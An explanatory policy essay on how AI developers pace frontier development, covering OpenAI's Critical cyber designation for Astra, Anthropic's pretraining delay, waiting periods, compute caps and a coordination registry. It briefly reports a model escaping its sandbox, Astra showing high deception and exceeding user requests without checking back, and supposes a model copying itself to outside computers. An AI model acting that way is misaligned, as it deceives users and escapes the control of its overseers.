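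A second problem made the slowdown more urgent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, separately from the evidence about Astra. Planners should also keep the two separate, because the pause can't be attributed to a capability threshold alone if an accident helped cause it.

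On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had defined this level well in advance, but the 2025 version of its framework did not specify which safeguards a Critical model would need. It said that OpenAI should halt development until someone had specified them. The company therefore had to work out its response when it already had the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

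A company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches them invites suspicion. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why the temptation to weaken rules is permanent: false alarms create pressure to relax standards, and vague commitments leave managers more freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. But companies also learn things about a dangerous ability that they could not have known when they wrote the rule. OpenAI did designate Astra as Critical two weeks after news of the rewrite, and it accepted an expensive safeguard, so this revision was not simply a way to escape the old rule. A company could make such revisions easier to trust by keeping the old rule for any model already in testing and applying the new one only to later models.

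### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks after the Critical designation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

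This is good evidence that a company will give up a launch because of a safety test. It is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because the problem was how the model behaved, and a less capable model could have been just as deceptive. A framework that checks only for dangerous abilities would have missed it, so companies also need a public standard for model behavior. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how far short the model fell or whether its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the same bar.

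OpenAI has started to describe such a standard. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

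Some critics think safety cases are the wrong tool for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. This is risky even for a driver who knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

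### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic paused with a wider safety margin. In November 2026 its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on advancing the models to safety projects, and that current models stay on sale.

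In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. No test result or incident forced the delay. The company set the standard and found that it fell short at about the same time, so the delay shows willingness to act but does not test a commitment made in advance. The release pause is closer to an if-then rule because it ends when the filters are good enough, but outsiders would need to know how Anthropic measures that to check whether the condition has been met.

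The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the length of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued.

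Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects this to gain more time than the training delay if companies repeat the wait with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence.

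| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates rely on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They do explain why a wait has a limited effect, since researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

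Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. If a new model had a 10 percent chance of being stolen in its first year, and six weeks of security work halved that chance, the delay would have been worth a great deal even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. To judge the delay, outsiders need to know which protections Anthropic had in January that it lacked in November.

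### Pressure from rivals

A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence to one that continues. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

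Some commitments openly allow for competitive pressure with an escape clause. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. The drawback is that the least careful developer can loosen the rules for every company with such a clause.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company wins recruits and customers by being responsible and competitors copy it. He grants in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that they can, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing to set the pace is winning. Amodei's newer proposals partly meet this objection. He wants a law that would require outside testing, give independent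 evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and let the government block a release or an internal training run. Lifland supports these measures but warns that officials would face contested judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is immature.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds that companies would share. At each one, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has left the exact threshold open, but suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2. Companies can measure it precisely, but it is a poor guide to particular abilities, as GPT-4's uneven exam results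 showed, so they would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power and auditors would verify the figures, so the rule would not require testing models. In their example, the share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the rest goes mainly to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. The rule would make the pace of development easier to measure, but auditors would still have to decide whether a project that makes a model both safer and more capable counts towards the cap.

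### What everyone else does after a crossing

A company that follows its own threshold rules still controls only its own response. Suppose a model copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself. The developer's framework might require it to stop using the model, while the cloud company hosting the copy has no plan, the government doesn't know whom to call, and rival developers don't know whether to check their own systems. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include triggers for action inside the company, but they lack agreed responses to a crisis that spreads beyond it.

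Uncertainty about where a danger begins makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. An invented example shows one reason. Suppose four companies would each lose 10 in a disaster, and each unit of safety spending costs 1. If everyone knows that four units will prevent the disaster, each company has good reason to pay for one, because a company that holds back saves 1 and loses 10. Now suppose the number of units needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each extra unit reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to the company that pays for it. No company buys a unit, although each one would be worth 2 to the four companies together.

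As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Other fields already have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to negotiate definitions during an emergency.

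Companies might file impressive plans and then ignore them. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests making them post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met, and rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies may also refuse to reveal plans that would help a competitor or an attacker, so the authority could publish the scenarios and restrict who sees the responses. These measures would not force anyone to cooperate, but a cloud company that had read the developer's plan would know before the crisis which machines it might have to switch off, and could check whether it had the staff and legal power to do so.

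### Writing a threshold that someone can use

The finance ministry could set a threshold for relying on software to forecast revenue. The threshold needs to be based on a result that officials can measure, such as the gap in accuracy between the software and the analysts on the same questions. The rule should state in advance how many questions the comparison requires and what happens if the result is unclear.

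It also needs a named person in charge. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, a month before Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The ministry could avoid such confusion by giving the decision to its chief economist, naming a deputy, and requiring a written answer within a month of each result.

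The response has to be ready before the software reaches the threshold. For the ministry, that means having legal authority to use the forecasts, a contract it can leave, and people trained to check the results. If these take 18 months to arrange, officials have to begin while the software is still clearly worse than the analysts. The gap at which they should start is the lead time multiplied by the speed at which the gap is closing. In Metaculus's tournaments, the bots gained about 19 points on the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, roughly a year. At that speed, 18 months of preparation would have to begin when the bots were about 28 points behind, which is further behind than they averaged in any published tournament.
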